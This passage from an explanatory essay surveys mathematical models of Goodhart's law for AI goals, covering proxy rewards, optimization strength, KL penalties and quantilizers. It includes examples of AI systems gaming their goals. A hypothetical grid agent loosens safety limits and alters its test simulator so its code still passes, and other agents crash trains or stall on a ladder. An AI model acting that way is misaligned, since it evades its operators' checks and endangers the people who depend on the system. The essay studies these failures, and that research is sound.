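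Neth also thinks the model covers too few kinds of proxy. It deals with subset proxies, which track some of what people care about and ignore the rest. A proxy could instead track everything with the wrong weights, or track something that tends to accompany what people want, as step counts tend to accompany health. The model can partly handle the step-count case, because the proof that omitted attributes fall to their minimum values requires only that the proxy increase with whatever it tracks.

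Neth would replace compactness with conditions about balance. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state keeps some omitted attribute above its floor. A maximizer of the proxy then never reaches a best state. Actual Balance is more demanding, because it requires that some omitted attribute be above its floor today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor be worse than today's world. A maximizer of the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. For instance, a university department that rewards only the number of publications may at first get more good research, but if its papers end up with no significance, no number of them will make up for that.

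Actual Balance is plausible for many things people value, but it comes close to assuming what it is meant to establish. Anyone who doubts that neglecting some attribute would be so bad can deny that the condition holds for it. The conclusion it supports is also much weaker than the fragility thesis, since a world worse than today's could still be very valuable. If the world of happiness and beauty starts with 3 units of each, Actual Balance holds, and the maximizer still ends up with about 64% of the best possible value.

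### Changing the proxy over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concluded that people should not give a system one goal and leave it alone. In a second version of their model, people check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the system a new proxy or switch it off.

This helps because the attributes that most need attention change as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value of a little more of it divided by the resources that this little more uses up:

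$$\text{sensitivity of attribute } i = \frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

Here *U* is true value, *C* is the use of resources, and *sᵢ* is the amount of the attribute. In the recommender example, the sensitivity is 1/(2*sᵢ*). At the start it is 1/6 for revenue and engagement and 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so the designers are right to reward revenue and engagement. Once all four attributes reach 5 units, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop. If they stop too late, they can undo the damage by rewarding diversity and well-being for a while.

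Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the proxy counts the most sensitive attributes, then near the present state any change that raises the proxy also raises true value. People can keep gaining by updating the proxy repeatedly. The guarantee depends on the system being efficient, meaning that it never gives up an omitted attribute without getting as much as possible of a counted one in return. A wasteful system could do enormous damage for a tiny gain in its proxy, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not stop them from changing its goal.

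People can reach the best possible state under an even stronger assumption. The system must hold every omitted attribute constant, and the proxy must always include both the most and the least sensitive attribute.

Neth is doubtful, because finding the most sensitive attributes would require measuring all of them, along with their effects on true value, and people who could do that would hardly need a proxy. A more modest plan is to pursue the best available proxy, watch whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stop when they get worse. This requires far less knowledge, but Neth points out that harm may appear only after a delay and that other causes may produce or hide it. The plan also does not guarantee any gain, since things might get worse immediately.

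In this model, an incomplete goal that would end in disaster if left unchanged can still be useful for a while, provided that people notice when it stops being useful and correct it in time.

### Goals that include everything but weigh it wrongly

Neth found that the earlier model left out wrong weights, which Cross and colleagues studied. What they call a tradeoff proxy increases with every attribute people care about, as true value does, and differs from true value only in how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another. Optimizing such a proxy without limit leads to the frontier, where increasing one attribute requires reducing another.

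Their theorem states that, when the possible amounts of each attribute are bounded, some tradeoff proxy brings true value down to a given level if and only if some point on the frontier is that bad. The worst outcome that wrong weights can produce is therefore the worst point on the frontier.

In one example, an AI agent buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant on a fixed budget. Its developers have trained it to account for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients mean fewer but nicer meals. Although the agent has accurate data on both quantities, a proxy for the tradeoff between them can be highest when it serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero.

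An agent can drive customer satisfaction to zero even when its proxy rewards satisfaction. Suppose meals *m* and satisfaction *s* are each measured from 0 to 1, and the budget limits *m*² + *s*² to 1. Let the proxy be *m*² + *s*²/2, which goes up whenever either attribute does. When the agent uses the whole budget, *s*² equals 1 − *m*², so the score is (1 + *m*²)/2, which is highest when *m* = 1 and *s* = 0. A developer who held the number of meals fixed and tested whether the agent prefers happier customers would find that it does.

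The farm in the earlier thought experiment had the same problem, since the AI cleared all the woodland even though woodland was in its goal. But including every attribute limits the damage. If the restaurant's owner values *m* + *s*, the best possible result is about 1.41 and the agent achieves 1. A fully catastrophic proxy can exist only if the frontier contains a state that is neither better in every respect nor worse in every respect than any other possible state. Cross and colleagues consider this possible but not very natural. The restaurant has no such state, because serving no meals to unhappy customers is clearly worse than serving many meals to them.

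As with the spike, Cross and colleagues prove only that bad tradeoff proxies exist. A restaurant agent whose weights are slightly wrong might still produce a result close to what its owner wanted.

### How much information a safe goal needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a minimum number of bits of information that a designer must supply to avoid bad proxies. The result concerns goals that score only outcomes, regardless of how the system brings them about.

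In this model, the designer's true reward assigns every outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer chooses a proxy in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the behaviour with the highest expected proxy score.

They measure performance against two baselines. One is the result of behaviour that reflects no information at all. A humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill. A superintelligent robot that maximized the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognize. Marklund and colleagues assume that skilful pursuit of an arbitrary goal is far worse than doing nothing useful. They set a safety threshold between the two baselines and call any result below it catastrophic. To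 stay above the threshold on average, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

$$\text{bits} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\times D\!\left(V^{\dagger}\,\middle\|\,\bar V+\tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right)$$

*V*† is the safety threshold. *V̄* and *σ̄* are the average and the standard deviation of true reward when the agent pursues the best arbitrary goal. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

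$$D(a\,\|\,b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

*D* reflects roughly how much information it takes to point to a safe outcome, which is more when safe outcomes are rare. With a threshold of 0.5, *D* is about 2.3 bits if *V̄* + *σ̄*/2 is 0.01, and about 9 bits if it is one in a million.

The multiplier 1/*p* arises because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might be in, and *p* is the highest attainability of any outcome. Because any single safe outcome may prove impossible, the designer needs a list of alternatives. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the list needs about a million entries.

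Marklund and colleagues use a toy case to show why the two factors multiply. They randomly divide all outcomes into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be possible. Nobody knows in advance which one, so in most groups the outcome that the proxy ranks highest has to be safe. If the values in one group can't be inferred from those in another, the designer needs separate information about each group.

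With *D* at 2.3 bits and a list of a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues imagine a far larger case, in which a coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid and an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. Specifying one such record might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of such records.

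Picking out a safe record, however, is different from writing down a complete one. It takes terabytes only if safe records are almost inconceivably rare, so the bound is prohibitive only on that assumption. The assumption may be right, since nearly every possible string of data is noise.

Even more depends on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, knowing that one outcome is good would not help predict the value of any other, and two records of the grid that differed by a single timestamp could have unrelated values. But humans tend to value similar outcomes similarly, so somebody who knows that a blackout in March is bad can guess that a blackout in April would be bad too.

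Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly relax the assumption. In a second theorem, they group outcomes into clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same value, but the values of different clusters are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given cluster. They argue that this chance may be as small as before, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, either all the outcomes in a cluster are possible or none are.

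The result depends on outcomes within a cluster being tied together like this. Suppose instead that a cluster contains a million outcomes, each with its own independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible. The chance that at least one is possible is about 63%, so the multiplier falls from a million to about 1.6, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 4 bits. A capable agent might have very many ways to keep the lights on, and people who want them on do not need one particular record of the grid. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about goals that generalize well, a subject that Marklund and colleagues largely leave to future work.

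Marklund and colleagues' story about how the grid agent could fail is more persuasive than the number of bits. The agent's proxy counts outages and checks whether its code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes reduce the outage count but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could fix this flaw once it was found, but Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all such flaws in advance. They suggest updating the proxy as the agent works or limiting the agent's capabilities, and they show that such limits can make even a poor proxy useful.

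### Mistaking means for ends

The spiked proxy is artificial, but the same three researchers had earlier found a small error that ordinary training could plausibly produce. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and just want to be healthy. If she dislikes it, an AI assistant that cannot tell the difference may cook her vegetables every night when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

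The model has three states: a waiting state, a stepping stone and a goal. The agent gets no points while it waits. Suppose each attempt to leave the waiting state has a 1% chance of reaching the stepping stone, where the agent loses 1 point per turn. From there it can go on to the goal, where it gets 100 points and is sent back to the waiting state. The best plan is always to keep moving, but because the agent spends most of its time waiting, it averages only about 0.97 points per turn.

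Suppose the proxy is right about the waiting state and the goal but gives the stepping stone 5 points instead of −1, because reaching it is a sign of progress. The agent then earns 5 proxy points per turn by staying on the stepping stone but only about 1 per turn by completing the full cycle, so it stays on the stepping stone forever. Its true reward is −1 per turn, the worst average possible in that world. Giving the stepping stone even 1 proxy point, an error of 2 points on a scale from −1 to 100, would have the same effect.

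The 2ε bound still holds here. With an error of 2 points, the agent can lose at most 4 points per turn, and it actually loses about 2. Both figures are larger than what the best plan earns, which is less than 1 point per turn. The error is small compared with the reward at the goal but large compared with what the agent can earn on average.

Marklund and colleagues proved a general version of this result for the three-state world. They consider proxies that mix a state's own reward with its value, meaning the reward the agent can expect to earn later from that state. The agent gets stuck, however small the share of value, if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait between visits to the goal is long enough.

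A common method of learning rewards from people can produce such mixtures. People compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes that they judge only the rewards within each clip. But people may also prefer a clip because it ends somewhere promising. Marklund and colleagues showed that if people choose this way between clips one step long, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward becomes a measure of how promising each state is. This happens even with unlimited data, because the assumption about how people choose is wrong. Longer clips produce a blend of reward and promise, which can be just as harmful.

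Borja Ibarz and colleagues saw a similar result in 2018 when they trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Apparently, the learned reward gave it credit for being on the way to the key, even if it never got there.

The agent in the three-state world has very little power, since it can only move between three states or stay put, and finding the best plan for its proxy takes almost no search. A small error can therefore produce the worst result available to a system even without great optimization power. In a small world, that result may still be trivial, such as a game character standing on a ladder. Marklund and colleagues caution that their theorem covers only this one example and that their exact definition of the mixture is probably too strict for real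 learned rewards.

They expect the same problem wherever the real goal is hard to revisit and a stepping stone is easy to revisit but unrewarding in itself. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In treatment, patients practise resisting a compulsion, perhaps for a minute at first and then for longer. A therapist trained on the judgements of professionals might learn to value the one-minute exercises for their own sake. A cured patient leaves and brings in no more reward, so the AI might repeat the short exercises indefinitely. The company running the service would presumably notice and fix this, but the AI might then get stuck at another step and need another fix.

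## Mathematical models of a slightly wrong goal pursued with limited power

Most of these theorems describe where a system ends up if nothing limits its search. Real systems stop earlier, because computing time runs out or their operators end the training. In many models, true value at first rises as search gets stronger, then falls, so the same slightly wrong goal can do good or harm depending on where the system stops.

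### A junction with two switches

Cross and colleagues give a simple example. Two trains are approaching a railway junction where an AI agent controls two switches. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight. An unnecessary turn delays the trains, so the value is 0.7 if only the second train turns and 0.4 if only the first does. If both turn, they collide, and the value is 0. The agent's proxy assigns the same values to the first three outcomes but 1.0 to the collision, so an agent that maximizes the proxy crashes the trains.

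Cross and colleagues do not say how likely each state is before the agent acts, so this example uses invented starting probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.399 and 0.001, in the order above. They might describe a careless signaller who causes one collision in every thousand pairs of trains.

In the Boltzmann form, a search strength of *k* = 20 gives about a 96% chance that both trains go straight and a 2.4% chance of a crash. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a junction where the initial probability of a crash is one in a million, with the difference added to the 0.4 state.

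| *k* | Chance of a crash | Expected proxy score | Expected true value | Expected true value if a crash starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 2.4% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 57% | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 150 | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

At first the agent mostly removes unnecessary turns, which people also want. True value peaks at about 0.88 near *k* = 16. By then the trains nearly always go straight, so avoiding turns adds little, and more search mainly makes crashes more likely. The proxy score rises throughout, so someone who watched only that score would miss the decline in true value.

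Making the crash harder to reach delays the fall. A crash becomes as likely as the straight route when

$$k = \frac{1}{1.0 - 0.9}\,\ln\frac{p(\text{straight})}{p(\text{crash})}$$

The crossover comes at a *k* of about 57 if a crash starts at one in a thousand and about 126 if it starts at one in a million. Because of the logarithm, making a crash much less likely at the start allows only moderately more search. Halving its starting probability adds about 7 to *k*. The crossover also depends on the fraction in front of the logarithm. If the proxy gave the crash 0.91 instead of 1.0, the crossover would come at about 570, although the proxy would still be wrong about the crash by 0.91 points.

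If the switches are built so that the trains cannot both turn at once, the crash stays at zero, and true value rises towards 0.9 without falling.

### When more search stops helping

For the Boltzmann form, a short calculation shows how fast true value changes as search gets stronger. With *u* for true value and *g* for the proxy score,

$$\frac{d}{dk}\,E_k[u] = \mathrm{Cov}_k(u, g)$$

The right-hand side is the covariance of true value and proxy over the outcomes the system produces at strength *k*. True value rises with *k* while this covariance is positive, meaning that outcomes with higher proxy scores also tend to be better, and starts to fall when it becomes negative. Testing the proxy on the starting distribution measures the covariance only at *k* = 0.

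At the junction, the covariance starts at about 0.044, so the first unit of search adds about 0.04 to true value. If all four states were equally likely at the start, the covariance would be about −0.01, and true value would fall from 0.5 without ever rising, even under the weakest optimization. This is because the proxy overrates the crash, which would already happen a quarter of the time by default.

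### Errors with thin and thick tails

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study proxies that are slightly wrong about every option. Each option's proxy score is its true value plus a random error, which in most of their cases is independent of the true value. They model optimization by keeping only the options with the highest proxy scores. Keeping the top one in 1,024 corresponds to 10 bits in Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power.

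These models' results depend mainly on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. Suppose true value and error both follow normal distributions with the same spread. The proxy is then poor, since half the variation in its scores is error. But the top tenth of options by proxy score still have an average true value 1.24 standard deviations above the mean. The top hundredth average 1.88 and the top thousandth 2.38. Each tenfold increase in selectivity raises the average true value, but by less than the one before.

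Within the selected group, however, the proxy's correlation with true value weakens as selection gets stricter. Among the top thousandth of options, the one with the highest score is only slightly more likely than the others to be the best. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that this correlation approaches zero, but extremely slowly if the proxy is good. If errors are a tenth as spread out as true values, the correlation remains useful until roughly one option in several billion trillion is selected.

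With an exponential error, which has a thicker tail, true value can stop rising. If true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the average error is 0.1, the average true value of the selected options levels off at about 0.9. Beyond that point, a stricter cutoff selects options with larger errors but leaves the mix of good and bad options unchanged.

Power-law errors have even thicker tails and can make selection counterproductive. Suppose again that true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The error is always at least 0.01, and it exceeds any larger number *x* with probability $(0.01/x)^{2.5}$. Only about one error in 300 is above 0.1, and one in 100,000 is above 1. The correlation between proxy and true value is above 0.99, so the proxy would look excellent in any ordinary test.

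| Options kept, by proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.95 |
| Top 1% | 0.99 |
| Top 0.02% | 0.88 |
| Top 4 in a million | 0.64 |
| Top 4 in 100 million | 0.52 |

An option with a small error cannot score much above 1. When the cutoff is far above 1, only options with very large errors pass, and those errors are as common among bad options as among good ones. Very strict selection therefore does little better than picking at random, as Carlsmith's argument from extremal Goodhart predicts.

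True value can have a thick tail too. If extraordinarily good options are more common than extraordinarily large errors, a very high score is more likely to come from a very good option, and the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave both true value and error power-law tails, with a thicker tail for error, the harm began only under strict selection. In one of their calculations, it appeared only at about 22 bits, which corresponds to selecting one option in four million.

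When errors may follow a power law, they also advise against keeping a smaller share than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true value. A correlation of 0.99 would allow selection down to the top 14%, and safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is only a rough guide. In the table above, it would stop selection at about the top 5%, although the best point is near the top 1%. With normal errors, no limit is needed.

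### Errors that depend on true value

In practice, errors are probably not independent of true value. A student who has learned little has more reason to cheat in an exam, so the weakest students' results may contain the largest errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption in two cases and names four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens as selection gets stricter | Example |
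|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | True value approaches its maximum and the proxy stays informative | True value has a thicker tail than the error |
| Benign | True value approaches its maximum, but its correlation with the proxy fades to zero | Normal true value and normal error |
| Weak | True value stays below some level short of its maximum | Independent power-law errors |
| Strong | True value falls to its minimum | The junction, where the agent ends up crashing the trains |

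El-Mhamdi and Hoang used two of these names differently. They called the law weak if the correlation among top options approaches zero and strong if it becomes negative, so they classed independent power-law errors as strong. The names in the table fit the fragility thesis better because they depend on how much value is lost.

In the normal case, dependence changes little. Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that if true value varies more than the error does, stricter selection raises true value without limit, whatever the correlation between the two. The average true value of the selected options grows in proportion to the cutoff *m*:

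$$E[u \mid \text{score} > m] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\,m$$

Here *a* is the variance of true value, *b* is the variance of the error, and *c* is their covariance. The numerator *a* + *c* is also the covariance of true value with the proxy, so its sign shows whether selecting on the proxy raises or lowers true value on average. If *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25 and selection does harm from the start. When true value and the error are jointly normal, the multiplier keeps the same sign as selection gets stricter, so a proxy that helps at first keeps helping.

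In their other case, the error is thick-tailed and tends to be largest where true value is lowest. Average true value falls from 1 towards its minimum of zero as the cutoff rises, which is strong Goodhart. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that it falls faster when the tail is thinner. This seems to contradict the earlier results, but a thinner tail also means that fewer options pass a given cutoff. If selection is measured by the share of options kept, average true value falls roughly in proportion to that share however thick the tail is, so keeping the top one in a thousand leaves about a thousandth of the original average.

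El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a worse case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value. An ordinary check for bias or noise would not reveal a problem. But the error has a thicker tail where true value is lower, and true value has no lower bound, so the average true value of the selected options falls without limit as selection gets stricter.

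Each of these examples was built to produce its result, so they show possible effects of dependence rather than typical ones. A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang models a more realistic mistake. In it, a recommender system repeatedly shows a user some content and asks whether they want more or less of some quality. The user's preferences drift towards what they have already seen. The designers test 100,000 versions of the algorithm on a simulated user but underestimate how quickly this happens.

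Across the versions, the designers' measure correlates at 0.8 with users' actual satisfaction. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, yields satisfaction of only 986, while the best version would have yielded 56,539. The designers lose 98% of the achievable satisfaction by choosing the version that scores highest on a measure with one wrong parameter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, but they suspect that this kind of feedback, in which an algorithm changes the people it is tested on, could make thick-tailed errors common.

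### Penalties for leaving the starting policy

Developers of language models already limit optimization in one way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer and then train the language model to score well on it. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which is how the model behaved before this training. The training objective is then

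$$E_P[g] - \beta\, D(P\,\|\,p)$$

where *p* is the starting policy, *P* is the new one, *g* is the reward model's score and β sets the size of the penalty. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, now between whole policies, and here it is measured in nats, units of about 1.44 bits.

The policy that maximizes this objective has the Boltzmann form, with *k* = 1/β, so a heavier penalty means weaker search. At the junction, the best point is about 1 nat from the starting policy, while crashing the trains every time is 6.9 nats away. A limit of 1 nat would therefore work very well there.

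Keeping a trained policy close to the starting policy would not work as a safeguard if the reward model's errors had heavy enough tails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies can then earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an extremely high score.

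For example, suppose that under the starting policy, scores above *t* occur with probability $1/t^3$. A policy that produces scores above 1,000 1% of the time raises the average by about 10 or more, with a divergence of about 0.15 nats. A policy that produces scores above a million one time in 100,000 raises the average by at least as much, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Pursuing rarer and larger errors can therefore make the penalty arbitrarily small while keeping the gain. Almost all of such a policy's outputs are the same as before, so people get about what they would have got without the training.

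If high scores become exponentially rare instead, so that a score above *t* has probability $e^{-t}$, raising the score by 10 takes about 10 nats at *t* = 1,000 and about the same at higher scores. The penalty then works as developers intend. In the thick-tailed case, the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann form is infinite for every *k* above zero, so no such *k* counts as mild.

Kwa and colleagues do not predict that training will find these policies. They think the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together, which might still produce good results. A ceiling on the reward also prevents the problem, but it can distort the goal. A stock-trading agent whose reward stops changing past some level of profit or loss has no reason to avoid a much larger loss.

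They also examined two existing reward models, one small and one medium-sized. Most of the results from scoring 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 answers from a language model suggested thin tails. They then searched directly for text that the medium-sized model would score very highly. Using the best string they found 1% of the time would take more than 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points. The search therefore found no exploit of the kind the theorem describes, though it could cover only a tiny part of the possible strings, and they did not run it on the small model. The results are somewhat reassuring about those two models but provide little evidence about later ones or about rewards from other sources, such as money earned.

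Kwa and colleagues also proved a positive result. If the error has a thin tail and is independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit. The result depends on that independence. In one of their examples, the proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad options but noisy about options within one standard deviation of the average. Its errors have thin tails and average zero at every level of true value. Yet the highest scores go mostly to middling options with large errors in their favor, so even the strictest selection usually picks a middling one. Experiments have found that true value can start to fall even with reward models of this general kind, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and true value is the most likely explanation.

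### Some optimization beats none

Marklund and colleagues follow their pessimistic theorem about capable agents with an optimistic one, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The baseline is the best behaviour available to an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings or people's preferences. If several behaviours are equally good given that ignorance, the agent starts by choosing among them at random. It then shifts its choices towards a proxy but is penalised for moving away from the random choice, as in RLHF.

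According to the theorem, however little information about people's preferences a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy within that limit, optimized to some positive level, does better on average than no optimization. The theorem requires only some chance that, in the actual world, one of the equally promising behaviours is better than another. The covariance formula suggests why. If a proxy has even a slight positive covariance with true value at the start, the first small step of optimization helps, and the damage from the proxy's worst errors comes later.

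So the theorem does not apply to every poor proxy. At the junction with four equally likely states, the proxy is right about three, yet any amount of search does harm. The theorem also gives no minimum size for the improvement, which could be too small to matter. But it does rule out the claim that every slightly wrong goal is useless at every level of power.

Most importantly, it does not show how to find the right level of optimization. At the junction, the best *k* depends on how likely a crash is at the start and how much the proxy overrates it, but a designer who knew about the overrating would correct the proxy instead. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more generally in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can write down true value as a formula. Nobody can therefore compute the tail of the proxy's error, or know in advance where optimization becomes harmful. They conclude that developers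 of general-purpose AI need to limit optimization, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent.

Their case for a limit is stronger than their claim that strong Goodhart is a plausible default. That claim assumes that the error has a thicker tail than the true value, on the grounds that a proxy leaves so many things unconstrained. Each of these gives the error room to grow, but this does not determine how fast large errors become rare. The measurements by Kwa and colleagues, though limited, are evidence against the assumption for two real reward models.

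People can also look for the turning point by experiment, raising *k* a little at a time and stopping when true value falls. At the first junction, the chance of a crash at the best point is already about 1.6%, so a few hundred trials would reveal the problem. This works only if people can recognize harm, survive it and turn the system back down.

It is harder when the bad outcome is rare at first. If the chance of a crash starts at one in a million, true value peaks near *k* = 39, where only about one trial in 6,000 ends in a crash. At *k* = 100, about 7% of trials do. An operator who tested the agent a few hundred times at *k* = 39 would probably see no crashes and might conclude that it was safe to raise *k* much further.

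*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, describes four forms of Goodhart's law that tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization power. The first is noise that inflates top scores, and the last is deliberate manipulation, which may begin only after testing is over. A system that handled the early forms well has therefore not been tested for the later ones, which is another reason to distrust a good record.

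Stopping when true value first falls may sometimes mean stopping too early. El-Mhamdi and Hoang ran numerical calculations with errors that follow a log-normal distribution, whose tail is thick but thinner than a power law's. True value rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level than before. They warn that the calculations may be unreliable and that the pattern may not hold in other settings.

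### Quantilizers

Another response is to choose a rule that limits harm even if nobody knows where the turn is. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed such a rule, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. Her quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top share *q*, and picks one of those at random in proportion to their original probabilities. A 1-quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero the quantilizer becomes a maximizer.

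At the junction with a 0.1% chance of a crash, a 0.1-quantilizer keeps the tenth of the starting probability with the highest proxy scores. That tenth consists of the crash's entire 0.001 and 0.099 from the straight route, so the trains crash 1% of the time and the expected true value is 0.891. This is slightly better than the Boltzmann form achieves at any *k*. A 0.01-quantilizer crashes the trains 10% of the time, for an expected true value of 0.81, and a 0.001-quantilizer always crashes them.

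The quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution *p*. If *c*(*a*) is the harm done by action *a*, and harm cannot be negative, it follows that

$$\sum_a \Pr(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is thus at most ten times that of the base distribution, and at the junction it is exactly ten times. The bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, however wrong the goal is. Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. *When to use quantilization* concludes that varying *q* gives the best available trade-offs between the proxy score and the guaranteed limit on harm.

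Quantilizing has an advantage over aiming for a good enough result. An agent with a modest target might build a maximizer because that is an effective way to reach it. MIRI notes that a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if the people it imitates would hardly ever hand their decisions to a maximizer. For the same reason, it would be unlikely to seize resources.

There are several problems with the guarantee:

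- It is only as good as the base distribution. Ten times a negligible risk may be acceptable, but if people already run a one-in-a-hundred risk of disaster, a factor of ten is no comfort. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution is supposed to come from.
- It weakens over repeated decisions. If harm comes only from a particular combination of two choices, quantilizing each one at *q* = 0.1 can make that combination 100 times as likely. With ten choices the factor can be ten billion. If the harms of separate choices simply add up, the factor stays at ten.
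- It ignores benefits. An ordinary action may have a small chance of doing great harm and an equal chance of doing great good, so that the two cancel out. A quantilizer may multiply the harm without multiplying the good.

Somebody must also choose *q*, which is another form of the problem of finding the right amount of optimization. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) lists as an open question how a quantilizing agent could set its own threshold while it learns. But a bad choice of *q* has limited consequences if people can estimate the risk of the base distribution. Someone who knows that signallers cause a crash one time in a thousand can set *q* to 0.1 and be sure that the agent will cause one at most one time in a hundred, without knowing that its goal overrates crashes.

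In a discussion in its newsletter, the research organization Forethought called training quantilizers an open problem. It proposes instead to make AIs risk-averse by giving them diminishing returns to resources, which is still compatible with maximizing expected utility.

*Explained simply quantilizers* describes a simpler substitute for a quantilizer when a model already produces reasonable outputs. The method samples *N* actions from the model and takes the one with the highest score. No action becomes more than *N* times as likely as it was under the model, so the guarantee matches that of a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*N*. At the junction, taking the best of 10 gives a crash rate just under 1% and a true value of about 0.89. The crash rate rises to 63% with the best of 1,000.

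### The reward for searching harder

Even if developers could easily build limited optimizers, they might not want to use them. Marklund and colleagues point out that limiting an AI's capabilities also limits the value it can produce. If the agent at the junction had the right values, every increase in *k* would make the trains run better, and an operator who kept *k* low out of caution would fall behind for no benefit. But nobody can tell from the proxy score alone whether the agent's values are right.

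Competition adds to the pressure to search harder. If two operators bid to run the junction and the railway judges them by the proxy, the one that runs its agent at *k* = 60 scores 0.96 and the one that stops at *k* = 16 scores 0.89, so the reckless operator wins the contract. Maier and colleagues observe that leading AI companies are building more autonomous systems because of their economic, scientific and military potential, which gives each company a reason to search harder than its rivals.

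This objection is about what people will choose and does not affect the bounds themselves. It is weaker where the harm is visible and falls on the buyer, since a railway would soon drop an operator whose trains collided more often than not. It is stronger where the damage is slow, hard to trace or borne by someone else. A limit on every developer would remove the advantage of searching harder, but no single limit would suit every system. A level of search that is safe at a junction where the chance of a crash starts at one in a million would cause a crash more often than not where it starts at one in a thousand.

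## Experiments that push harder on a learned goal

The agent at the junction overrates a crash because its inventors wrote that error into the example. A system that learns its goal from data may make other kinds of error, and Katja Grace expects them to be much milder. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) compares Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom to a drawing of a face without a nose. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose and ruin the face, but programs trained on photographs almost never make that mistake. One such program displays its faces online, and hardly any look misshapen, though Grace once saw one made of neon green goo.

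Grace guesses that in 2009 people still expected to write human values down by hand, which is when values get left out. A learned goal would more likely contain many small errors, such as a slightly different concept of justice or a little too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy. Grace could not describe an error of that size that would be catastrophic.

A face generator produces typical faces, not the most face-like image possible. One reader of an earlier essay by Grace therefore proposed a harder test, which is to find the image that a cat-recognition program scores highest as a cat. If that image looks like a cat, then by analogy the world that a machine scores highest might be pretty good too. In the Boltzmann form, drawing typical samples corresponds to *k* = 0, and looking for the top-scoring image corresponds to a very large *k*.

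### The images that classifiers score highest

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had already run a similar test in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used a search modelled on evolution, which changes images at random and keeps whichever scores highest in each category. They first tried it on a network that recognizes handwritten digits with an error rate below 1%. In fewer than 50 rounds, the search found images that looked like static to a person but that the network classified as particular digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

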